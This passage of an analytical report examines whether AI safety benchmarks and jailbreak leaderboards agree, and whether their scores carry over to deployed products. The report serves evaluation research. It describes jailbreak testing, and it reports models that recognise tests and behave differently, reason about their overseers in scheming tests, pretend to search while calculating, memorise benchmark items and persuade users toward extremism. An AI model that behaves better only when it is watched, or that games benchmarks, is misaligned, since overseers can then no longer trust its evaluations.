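where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. A ρ of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no overall relationship. Suppose three tests rank three models, with 1 as the safest:

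| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Model C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Tests 1 and 2 give A the same rank but swap B and C. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5. Tests 1 and 3 give opposite orders, so their ρ is −1.

Kendall's W measures the agreement among all the tests at once, from 0 to 1. It uses the sum of each model's ranks, which is 5 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. If the tests agreed completely, the sums would be 3, 6 and 9. W is the spread of the actual sums divided by the spread under complete agreement, where spread is the total of the squared distances from the average sum, 6. The spread is 2 here and 18 under complete agreement, so W = 2 ÷ 18 = 0.11.

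Some models will do well on several tests by luck, so W averages above zero even for random rankings. The average is 1 divided by the number of tests, which is 0.33 for three tests and 0.25 for four. A W of 0.11 is therefore less agreement than three random rankings would usually show.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and fifty-three models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models from 31 families. Seventeen benchmarks cover abilities such as reasoning and knowledge. The other 39 cover safety, which the researchers divided into seven concepts: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection (recognising unsafe material), bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour.

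They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best model barely beat the median one and four because the results depended too much on how models formatted their answers. Among the remaining 48, benchmarks for the same ability usually ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlation between two benchmarks was frequently close to zero or negative.

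Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted a model's answers in two ways: from one hidden trait for both benchmarks, and from a separate trait for each. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, using separate traits should improve the predictions only slightly. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using separate traits raised the score by 0.012 for benchmarks of the same ability and by 0.032 for benchmarks of the same safety concept.

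The ability benchmarks may agree with one another because they all measure general ability, even if none of them isolates the skill in its name. A reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark about as well as with another reasoning benchmark. The open models also ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so almost any test of ability would place the largest well above the smallest.

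Refusal and over-refusal stand out among the safety benchmarks because their scores are strongly inversely related. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. Using two traits instead of one improved predictions by 0.062 for these pairs, more than for any other pairing of concepts. This supports Artificial Analysis's decision to test both in its Safety Index. It also makes the weight given to each very important, because many models that gain on one part of the index will lose on the other.

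Desai and colleagues also tested whether the scoring format affects agreement. They sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, open answers that a program checks against a key, and open answers that a language model judges. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks judged by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept vanished.

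Judges' shared errors could explain part of this. A benchmark's format may also change which behaviour it measures. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5 classified nearly all of the harmful requests correctly, yet jailbreaks still got it to answer many of them. A model like this could score well on a multiple-choice test by recognising harmful requests, even though an open-ended test would show that it can be made to answer them. The rankings from one multiple-choice refusal benchmark were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from the open-ended refusal tests.

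The study covers only single questions in English or other Latin-script languages, so it provides little evidence about long attacks or agents, which limits its relevance to jailbreak rankings. But its findings held up when the researchers analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately, so a few outdated models are unlikely to have caused the disagreement.

### Safety scores that follow ability

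Ren and colleagues showed in 2024 that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow their general ability. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a developer trains a more capable model and presents the resulting rise in safety scores as progress on safety.

Desai and colleagues extend that finding to more concepts and to individual benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to ability tests than to one another. BBQ, the bias benchmark that supplies most of the questions in HELM Safety, shows how this can happen. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

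BBQ's accuracy score was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Developers who report only one bias result for a new model often choose this score, so a model that reasons better can appear less biased. In the same check, OR-Bench, which Artificial Analysis uses in adapted form to measure over-refusal, fitted its own label far better than it fitted any of the three abilities the researchers tried.

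Whether a safety benchmark tracks general ability can depend on which score researchers take from it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an agent did and decides which are unsafe. The average of a model's accuracy on unsafe records and its accuracy on harmless ones correlated at 0.71 with its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but accuracy on the harmless records alone correlated at only 0.16.

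R-Judge's official score has a different problem. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores

F1 = 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 models with valid results score lower than that, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

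A lack of ability can also make a model look safe. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and scores how much of each it completes, without separating refusal from failure. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models. But it labelled only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless, the worst result, and came second to last in resisting prompt injection. It may have refused many of the AgentHarm tasks or been unable to finish them. A buyer would want to know which, because a more capable model that refused no more often would do more damage.

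More capable models don't always score higher on safety. Across 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). It would therefore be a mistake to correct every safety score for capability in the same direction.

### Four tests of AI agents

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared rankings on four benchmarks, using twelve models. AgentHarm tests harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent under pressure to reach a target breaks ethical or legal rules. These are some of the results, as rates of unsafe behaviour:

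| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on ODCV-Bench and tied for last on AgentDojo. For the 11 models with results on every test, Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 and conclude there is no evidence of agreement. The scores in their table give a W of about 0.19 if tied models share a rank, which is still below the average of 0.25 expected from four random rankings.

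InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to this result. Ten of the 11 models scored zero, and Grok's 2% represents one successful attack out of 50. Llama 4 Maverick, the only model with a high attack success rate on InjecAgent, is missing from the calculation because technical limits kept it from finishing AgentHarm. InjecAgent separated the older models in Wang and colleagues' study well, with success rates from 6% to 69%, so it seems to have become too easy for newer models.

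AgentDojo's results are harder to accept. Although both benchmarks test prompt injection, every attack in AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while none in InjecAgent did. Li and colleagues think the AgentDojo scores are real and that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones. They note that models rank similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces.

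A reversed scale would produce the same consistency. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" value, which is correct only if a high value means that the attack failed. If a high value means that the attack succeeded, every attack on the three models failed and 60% of those on Grok succeeded. Grok would then be the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks, and W would rise to about 0.56. Random rankings would agree this much only about once in 70 tries.

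The paper contains no direct evidence of such a mistake. But CAISI's earlier tests also found leading American models much harder to hijack than DeepSeek's, which fits poorly with a 100% failure rate. Reading a few transcripts of the AgentDojo runs could settle the matter. Until then, the study is weak support for the claim that agent benchmarks contradict one another, because its result depends heavily on one column.

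### Seven models or eighteen

Small panels of models can create spurious disagreement between benchmarks. Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.02 between performance on AgentHarm and success at recognising R-Judge's harmless records. When they had results for only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which could easily have been explained by cautious models refusing harmful tasks but also raising false alarms.

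To see how often this could happen, Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of these sets, the correlation was either at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. The correlation across all 18 models is also unstable. It ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out.

When two rankings of n models are unrelated, chance typically moves ρ away from zero by about 1 ÷ √(n − 1), which is 0.71 for three models, 0.41 for seven, 0.24 for 18 and 0.14 for 53. Chance therefore affects Desai and colleagues' results much less than those of smaller studies. With 11 models and four tests, Li and colleagues would have needed a W of about 0.46 to rule out chance, so they could have missed moderate agreement.

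Small panels of models can also make benchmarks appear to agree more than they do. In Wang and colleagues' first nine models, accuracy on R-Judge's harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation fell to the 0.16 mentioned above. The early figure alone would have looked like a striking example of safetywashing.

The two monthly top tens from F5 Labs, CASI and its counterpart for agents (ARS), show how quickly such figures can change. For models that appear in both, the correlation was as follows in 2026:

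| Month | Models in both top tens | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| May | 8 | 0.57 |
| June | 8 | 0.79 |
| July | 7 | 0.96 |
| August | 4 | 0.00 |

Neither the July nor the August results establish whether the two scores measure the same thing. The scores appeared closely related in July and unrelated in August, but only four models appear in both August lists, and those lists leave out weaker models, on which the scores might agree.

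### The public boards side by side

Buyers are more likely to see a public leaderboard than a study of correlations, so it would help to know whether the leaderboards agree. They are hard to compare because their operators test different models at different times. The test date matters even when a model's name stays the same. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test change from day to day, and takes this as evidence that developers keep adjusting their safeguards.

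Six models allow a match by exact version:

| Model | FAR.AI, July: universal jailbreaks found | CASI score (higher is safer) | 0DIN: share of probes that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 98.01 (August) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 91.62 (June), 89.67 (July) | – |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 65.35 (June), 78.47 (July) | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 98.30 (April), 97.40 (August) | 14% |
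| GPT-5.4 | – | 94.36 (April), 95.42 (May) | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | – | 89.61 (April) | 34% |

FAR.AI and F5 Labs agree about Claude Fable 5, which resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks and came first on F5 Labs' CASI a week after FAR.AI published its results. They seem to disagree about GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, but on CASI, GPT-5.5 scored 26 points below Claude in June and 11 points below in July. It also scored below Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, in both months.

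Both results can be right because FAR.AI counts only universal jailbreaks. A model with no universal jailbreaks can still be vulnerable to many narrower attacks, so other tests may be able to distinguish between models that all score zero in FAR.AI's count.

The other three models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* were missing from CASI's August top ten, where the tenth-place score was 89.79. That fits FAR.AI's poor results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did as well as Claude Fable 5. The missing models may have scored too low or may not have been tested.

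F5 Labs and 0DIN disagree more sharply. GPT-5.4 was fourth on CASI in April and May, yet it has the highest attack success rate of the 26 models on 0DIN. Claude Haiku 4.5 was first on CASI from April to June but is fifth from the bottom on 0DIN, where its attack success rate is about twice the average, though well below those of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

For these three models, the rank correlation between CASI in April and 0DIN is 0.5, because both rank Claude Haiku 4.5 first but order the other two differently. With only three models, random rankings would agree at least this well half the time. The reversal is also slight. Of 1,385 probes, 492 succeeded against GPT-5.4 and 465 against Grok 4.20, a difference of two percentage points. The large disagreement is about whether GPT-5.4 is a strong or a weak model.

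Part of that disagreement may come from timing. GPT-5.4 left CASI's top ten in June, when a score of 64.33 was enough for tenth place. Either F5 Labs dropped the model from the list, or the model's score fell by more than 30 points in a month. If the score fell, F5's newer attacks would have brought its ranking closer to 0DIN's, and the disagreement seen in May might have been gone by June.

Gray Swan's newest reports cover GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models, which came out after FAR.AI's tests and F5's August board. On CASI in August, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked ninth and Nemotron-3 Ultra ranked fifth, whereas in Gray Swan's November challenge GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest. These results come from different models tested three months apart, so the reversed order of the two families doesn't necessarily mean the boards disagree.

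Gray Swan's own tests rank the newest releases in the same order. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6.2 Sol, which did better than Gemini 4 Neon, on chemical misuse, biological misuse and cheating by agents. Three unrelated rankings of three models would all match by chance only 1 time in 36. These rankings are not independent, though, because one company designed all three tests and the two misuse tests are built alike.

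The Artificial Analysis Safety Index doesn't belong in the same comparison as the other boards, because it is the only one that factors in over-refusal. A model could rank lower on the index than on FAR.AI's board only because it refuses too much, which would not be a disagreement about jailbreaks. The index's separate refusal rates are a closer match to the other boards.

The boards agree most about Grok, at least until the summer of 2026. Grok 4.5 was the weakest of FAR.AI's four models, Grok 4.20 is second from the bottom on 0DIN, and Grok 4.20 was by far the most likely to carry out harmful tasks in Li and colleagues' AgentHarm tests. CASI is the exception, ranking Grok 4.20 sixth in April. The boards also tend to rate Google's models poorly, but this evidence is weaker because each board tested a different version. FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0DIN has Gemini 3.5 Flash third from the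 bottom, and Gemini 3 Pro was well outside CASI's top ten in March.

### Whether disagreement means the tests are bad

Many researchers would reply that safety has many dimensions, so tests of it should disagree. Wang and colleagues say of their own results that the benchmarks measure different behaviours, and that disagreement does not make any of them invalid. Desai and colleagues draw a comparison with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It combines five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, and can be useful even if the signs don't rise and fall together.

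If this reply is right, tests of different harms may disagree, but tests of the same harm should still agree. Wang and colleagues found one good example when they compared AgentHarm with StrongREJECT, which they ran with three kinds of jailbreak. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, and after an adjustment for general knowledge, their correlation across 19 models was 0.72. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 0.17 to 0.97 depending on which developers' models were included, but it is clearly positive.

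Other evidence suggests that safety's many dimensions don't fully explain why benchmarks disagree. Desai and colleagues found weak agreement among benchmarks with the same label, and one benchmark's results for gender bias were closer to its own results for racial bias than to another benchmark's results for gender bias. If safety's many dimensions were the whole explanation, two benchmarks' results on the same subject should be closer than one benchmark's results on different subjects. However, labels such as "bias" and "refusal" are broad, so some of these benchmarks may measure different things under one name. The tests would then be less faulty, but their names would be less useful to a buyer.

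Tests disagree even on the narrower subject of persuasion. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran 15 models through nine published tests of persuasive ability. Developers use such tests to judge whether a model could manipulate people. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average correlation among the eight tests with reliable scores was 0.25, and random noise is unlikely to explain such a low figure.

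Dementaviciute and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to refusals. Some models willingly argue for eating less meat but refuse to play a con artist. The researchers counted refusals as zero persuasion, which lowered the agreement by about a quarter. The tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, but the tests of manipulation did not agree with them or with one another. A low score can therefore mean that a model is unable to manipulate people or that it refuses to, and a jailbreak might remove the safeguards behind a refusal.

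The reply is therefore a good explanation of why results differ between, for example, a jailbreak test and a test of cheating by agents. It works less well for 0DIN and CASI, which are both presented as measuring resistance to jailbreaks but placed GPT-5.4 near opposite ends of their lists. Their collections of attacks differ, and their judges and dates may too, but a customer comparing them still gets incompatible answers about how well GPT-5.4 resists jailbreaks.

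If a model's resistance to jailbreaks is a poor predictor of how it behaves as an agent, a high rank on one leaderboard doesn't justify calling it the safest model overall. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting a safety score together with what it measures, how the testers calculated it and which models they included. They also warn that replacing one benchmark with another can change the ranking, which matters to a company that switches tests between purchases.

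## Whether a test score carries over to the product people use

Testers usually access a model through its API, the interface companies use to build the model into their own software. Most people use the model in a chat app or an office program, where it has different standing instructions, perhaps different filters, and sometimes less time to reason. A leaderboard score therefore describes a system that is similar, but not identical, to the product they use.

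### What testers connect to

The newest F5 Labs leaderboard ranks models at particular reasoning settings, such as "Grok 4.7 High" and "Claude Fable 5.1 Max Effort". Either model might place differently with less reasoning.

FAR.AI sent its attacks straight to the developers' APIs and scored the text that came back. Some of the techniques that Timm and colleagues list write the system prompt or insert invented earlier turns into the conversation. A programmer can do both, but someone typing into a chat app normally can't. (They also write that each attack went out as a single user message, so it is unclear how often they used these techniques.)

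Changing only the system prompt can greatly change a model's score. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, some about harmless human proteins and others about dangerous toxins and pathogens. They also tried four other system prompts on five of the models, using 36 of the requests. The refusal rates of the models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon changed by 27 to 87 percentage points, while those of two Claude models changed by at most seven. The companies' ranking stayed the same.

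Weidener and colleagues suspect that Claude was steadier because most of the refusals came from a filter in Anthropic's service, not from the model itself. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91% of all the requests, so its refusal rate could not have risen much in any case. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate could have risen more, since it answered about two thirds of the harmless requests. If the explanation is right, these refusal rates describe Anthropic's service, and the same model might refuse less elsewhere.

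Testers who work with a developer before a release may get yet another system. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) distinguishes access with the normal filters on, access with them off, and access to a "helpful-only" model that never had harmlessness training. It also reports that outside assessors of GPT-5 Thinking received early versions as well as the final candidates. A published result means little unless the testers say which version they tested and whether the filters were on.

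### One name, several hosts

MLCommons graded two older Mistral models, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, with and without a filter on their answers. Both earned "Fair" through the plain API and "Good" with the filter.

Another difficulty is that some resellers offer well-known models more cheaply, or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them, without disclosing where their access comes from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs and found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers. They started with 92 projects that used language-model APIs, drawn from two 2024 conferences, and 21 of those relied on at least one shadow API.

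They then compared three of the services with the official ones. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. In safety tests, the resellers' harmfulness scores ranged from somewhat below the official figure to almost twice that figure. The researchers also tested 24 of the resellers' endpoints with a fingerprinting method, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, and 11 failed. The method is probabilistic, so a failure doesn't prove that a reseller swapped the model. But a researcher who tests "GPT-5 mini" through such a service may publish another model's safety score under that name.

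### Open-weight models without filters

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services. It runs open-weight models locally, without the safety classifiers that screen requests and answers. Its stated aim is to simulate what a motivated attacker could do with each model.

Testing open-weight models without a filter makes sense because someone planning an attack can download the model and leave the filter off, which is impossible with Claude or GPT. Testing with a filter would count protection that the attacker would never install. It would also be hard to choose a filter, since every host can use its own or none. The open models tested for *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, showed no sign of working filters.

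The choice is less suitable for a bank that wants to run an open-weight model for its own staff. The bank controls the filter and its staff can't remove it. Suppose the model refuses 85% of harmful requests and a filter catches 80% of the harmful answers that remain. Only 3% get through, so the combined system stops 97% and does better than a closed service that stops 96%. On a leaderboard that tests the open model without its filter, the same model would trail by 11 points. (The filter would also block some harmless requests, and might do worse on the cases that had already fooled the model.)

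The unfiltered score can also overstate a model's safety, because an attacker who can leave out the filter can also train the model to stop refusing, and Artificial Analysis tests models with their trained refusals in place. Its scores for open-weight models therefore fall between what the bank would get and what a skilled attacker would get. They are most useful for comparing open-weight models with one another, and the firm charts these models separately, which makes that easier. A buyer choosing between an open and a closed model should test the open one with the filter it plans to use.

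Developers could help by publishing results with and without safeguards, as FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. In its tests of older models, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. But o1 correctly answered 70–75% of questions on a test of hazardous chemical knowledge, compared with 45% for Gemini. A jailbreak of o1 would therefore probably have given an attacker more help, which the compliance rates alone don't show.

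### How quickly scores expire

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July. The number of universal biological jailbreaks the expert found fell from ten to zero, so anyone who repeated the June finding about biology in late July was describing a model that xAI had already replaced. A warning about Grok and explosives or hacking would still have been accurate, because the counts in the other domains stayed level or rose.

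The fall to zero may exaggerate the improvement, since an attack whose success rate dropped from 80% to 70% would disappear from FAR.AI's count.

Grok's scores on F5 Labs' CASI index have swung much further. Grok 4.20 scored about 90 in April. In July, F5 Labs (2026) listed Grok 4.3 among the latest flagship models with a score of 16.25, in an article dated the same day as xAI's report on Grok 4.5. Grok 4.7 now scores about 93. Changes in F5 Labs' attacks are unlikely to explain swings of more than 70 points, because the leading models' scores moved far less. FAR.AI has not published a result for Grok 4.7, so its July findings can't confirm or refute the recovery.

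A new version can also become more restrictive without becoming safer. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of Weidener and colleagues' harmless protein requests, and Opus 4.7 refused 77%. Both refused every request in the most dangerous group, so a test containing only those requests would have shown no difference, even though a biologist using both models would have noticed the change immediately.

Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. In 2025 FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as joining extremist groups, without any jailbreak. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that the companies' newer models did this much less often, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were new releases, but the third model was an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro with the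 same name, so people could not tell from the name that the earlier result was out of date.

Leaderboards handle updates differently. Gray Swan puts a measurement date on each chart and keeps a public log of changes. Artificial Analysis left its launch results in the original article and updates a separate live page, so two people can correctly quote different scores from the same index. FAR.AI promises to add new models as they appear, and F5 Labs publishes monthly editions.

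### Learning the test

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on the test questions. This can happen by accident, because public benchmarks end up in the collections of text that models learn from. *Baszta* (2026) describes this happening to a safety filter for Polish text. The filter's training data contained 899 of the 900 examples in a public benchmark and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial version. The filter scored 0.997 out of 1 at detecting unsafe text and did no worse on the adversarial examples. Its developers found the overlap by searching for exact matches and discarded the test results.

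*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a widely used prompt injection detector got a perfect score on a test that overlaps with public data. Memorisation is a likely explanation, though the overlap doesn't prove it.

*CoEval* (2026) shows how far memorisation can distort a ranking. A model with only half a billion parameters, trained to memorise 200 public science questions, outranked GPT-4o mini on those questions but not on 100 new ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in models that developers had released. Across 20 benchmarks, some models could reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. The ranking changed when the researchers gave no credit for these items.

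These last two studies concern general ability, not refusals. A refusal test would probably be easier to cheat on, since the model only has to refuse a few hundred familiar prompts, not remember an answer to each. But that doesn't show that any particular model's safety score is inflated.

Developers can also train against known attacks. This makes a model safer against people who copy those attacks, but the score may overstate how well it resists new ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, compared five models' safety scores on public benchmarks with their scores under jailbreak attacks:

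| Model | Public benchmarks | Jailbreak attacks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 37 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 47 points |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 51 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 47 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 20 points |

Grok moves from last place to second, although Ma and colleagues write that it "ranks last or near-last across all dimensions". The drops don't prove that developers tuned their models to the benchmarks, because jailbreaks are harder to resist than plain requests and one of the five benchmarks measures bias, which jailbreaks don't target.

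A better check keeps the harmful goals the same and changes only the wording. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) rewrites harmful tasks from MLCommons' AILuminate in literary and scholarly styles. A model that refuses the original but not the rewritten version has learned to recognise particular wording more than the danger. Grok 4.6 may show a similar problem, since xAI's own figures show that it improved on the company's standard jailbreaks but got worse on a public set.

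### Recognising the test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the difference. They asked each model whether each of 413 test transcripts and 333 real-use transcripts came from a test, wording the question in up to five ways. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families.

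OpenAI's tests were even easier to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. In 62–76% of runs testing for scheming and reward hacking, GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how someone might be overseeing it, but it did so in only 0.12% of real conversations.

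Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on FORTRESS, one of the benchmarks Artificial Analysis adapted for its index. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. To check that the reasoning caused the difference, they inserted such thoughts into runs that had none, and 10 of the 11 inserted passages moved compliance in the predicted direction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise reports that open models' ability to detect a test doesn't always match their tendency to behave differently in it.

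This problem is probably less serious for jailbreak scores than for tests of agents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the Beam model made remarks about being in a test about as often in most of its developers' safety tests as in real use, with the jailbreak test as the exception. Real jailbreaks look just as artificial, though, so an attacker who sends the same text should get much the same answer as a tester. But an agent that behaves honestly because it suspects a test may cheat when doing someone's actual work.

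### Comparing tests with what happened in ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues checked OpenAI's predictions against how its models behaved after release. OpenAI's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers looked at types of forbidden content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common in ChatGPT from one model to the next. The system-card tests correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

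The proposed alternative starts with real conversations from the previous model. Researchers remove the last answer, have the new model write another, and count how often it misbehaves. This predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time on the same types of content. The two percentages match 7 and 12 correct predictions out of 13, so the sample was probably small. Still, the result is more credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI's own published tests.

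For GPT-5.4, the new method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would also be unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The method is therefore more useful for measuring everyday misbehaviour than for measuring how a model responds to a rare, determined attacker, which still requires jailbreak tests.

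### Secret questions and surprise tests

Test makers usually keep their questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Gray Swan does this with all its items, so outsiders can't check them. Scale AI uses both public and private prompts for its FORTRESS leaderboard, which seems a better compromise. Outsiders can judge the quality of the public prompts, and a model that does much better on those than on the private ones may have been trained on them.

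However, private test questions don't stay entirely private, because testing a closed model means sending them to its developer's servers. The Future of Life Institute's indicator mentions an arrangement, available on request before a release if technically feasible, under which the developer keeps no data from outside testers. Without such an arrangement, the questions stay secret only if the developer chooses not to look at them.

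Testers can also write new questions for each round. *CoEval* generated 400 and found that none shared a run of 13 words with any of the 491 items it checked from five public benchmarks. New questions can't have leaked, but somebody has to check that they are sound, and changing them makes it harder to compare this month's scores with last month's.

FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI offers the unredacted report on request to governments, safety institutes, established security researchers and leading developers. The companies on the leaderboard can therefore study the attacks in detail, while their customers have to trust FAR.AI's summary.

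Unannounced tests come closest to measuring the product people use. The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests gave companies no chance to prepare, but the office withheld the names, so nobody could repeat a test on the same product. In Gray Swan's anonymous competitions, the attackers don't know which model they are attacking, but the test isn't hidden from the developer.

Outsiders can also make tests more realistic by using real conversations. Williams and colleagues tried their method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, in place of OpenAI's private records. The method did better than chance, correctly predicting about 64% of the time which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less in ChatGPT. Anyone with API access can try it on rival companies' models, but nobody has yet shown that it works as well on those.

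## What a difference between two scores can support

Even a test that matches the product exactly uses only a sample of the attacks people might try, so part of any difference between two scores is due to luck. This sampling error is fairly easy to estimate, and the estimate shows which leaderboard differences are too small to distinguish from luck.

### How many places the data support

FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques on each of four models. A different 1,000 would have given slightly different counts, so Timm and colleagues publish a 95% Wilson confidence interval with each count. If they repeated the search many times with new random draws, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For x successes in n tries, with p = x ÷ n and z = 1.96, the interval is

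[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

When no attack succeeds, the more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval from zero to zero. That interval is too narrow, because even 1,000 failed attacks don't prove that no attack could work.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 tries | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 5.0–8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.1–2.8% |
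| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0–0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0–0.4% |

These results support three tiers, with Grok last, Gemini above it, and Claude and GPT tied at the top. The data don't show which of those two is more secure, or that they are equally secure. True rates of 0.3% and 0.01% would both fit the results, although one is 30 times the other.

Timm and colleagues describe "a clear two-tier structure", with Grok and Gemini together in the lower tier. This grouping is enough for readers who only want to know whether FAR.AI found any universal jailbreaks, but it leaves out a real difference between Grok and Gemini.

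The true uncertainty is larger than the table shows because the formula treats the 1,000 attacks as independent. FAR.AI built them on 23 core strategies, or about 43 attacks per strategy, so if one attack works on Grok, many others that share its strategy may work for the same reason. Similarly, you would learn less about a country by interviewing 43 people in each of 23 villages than by interviewing 1,000 people spread across it, because neighbours resemble one another.

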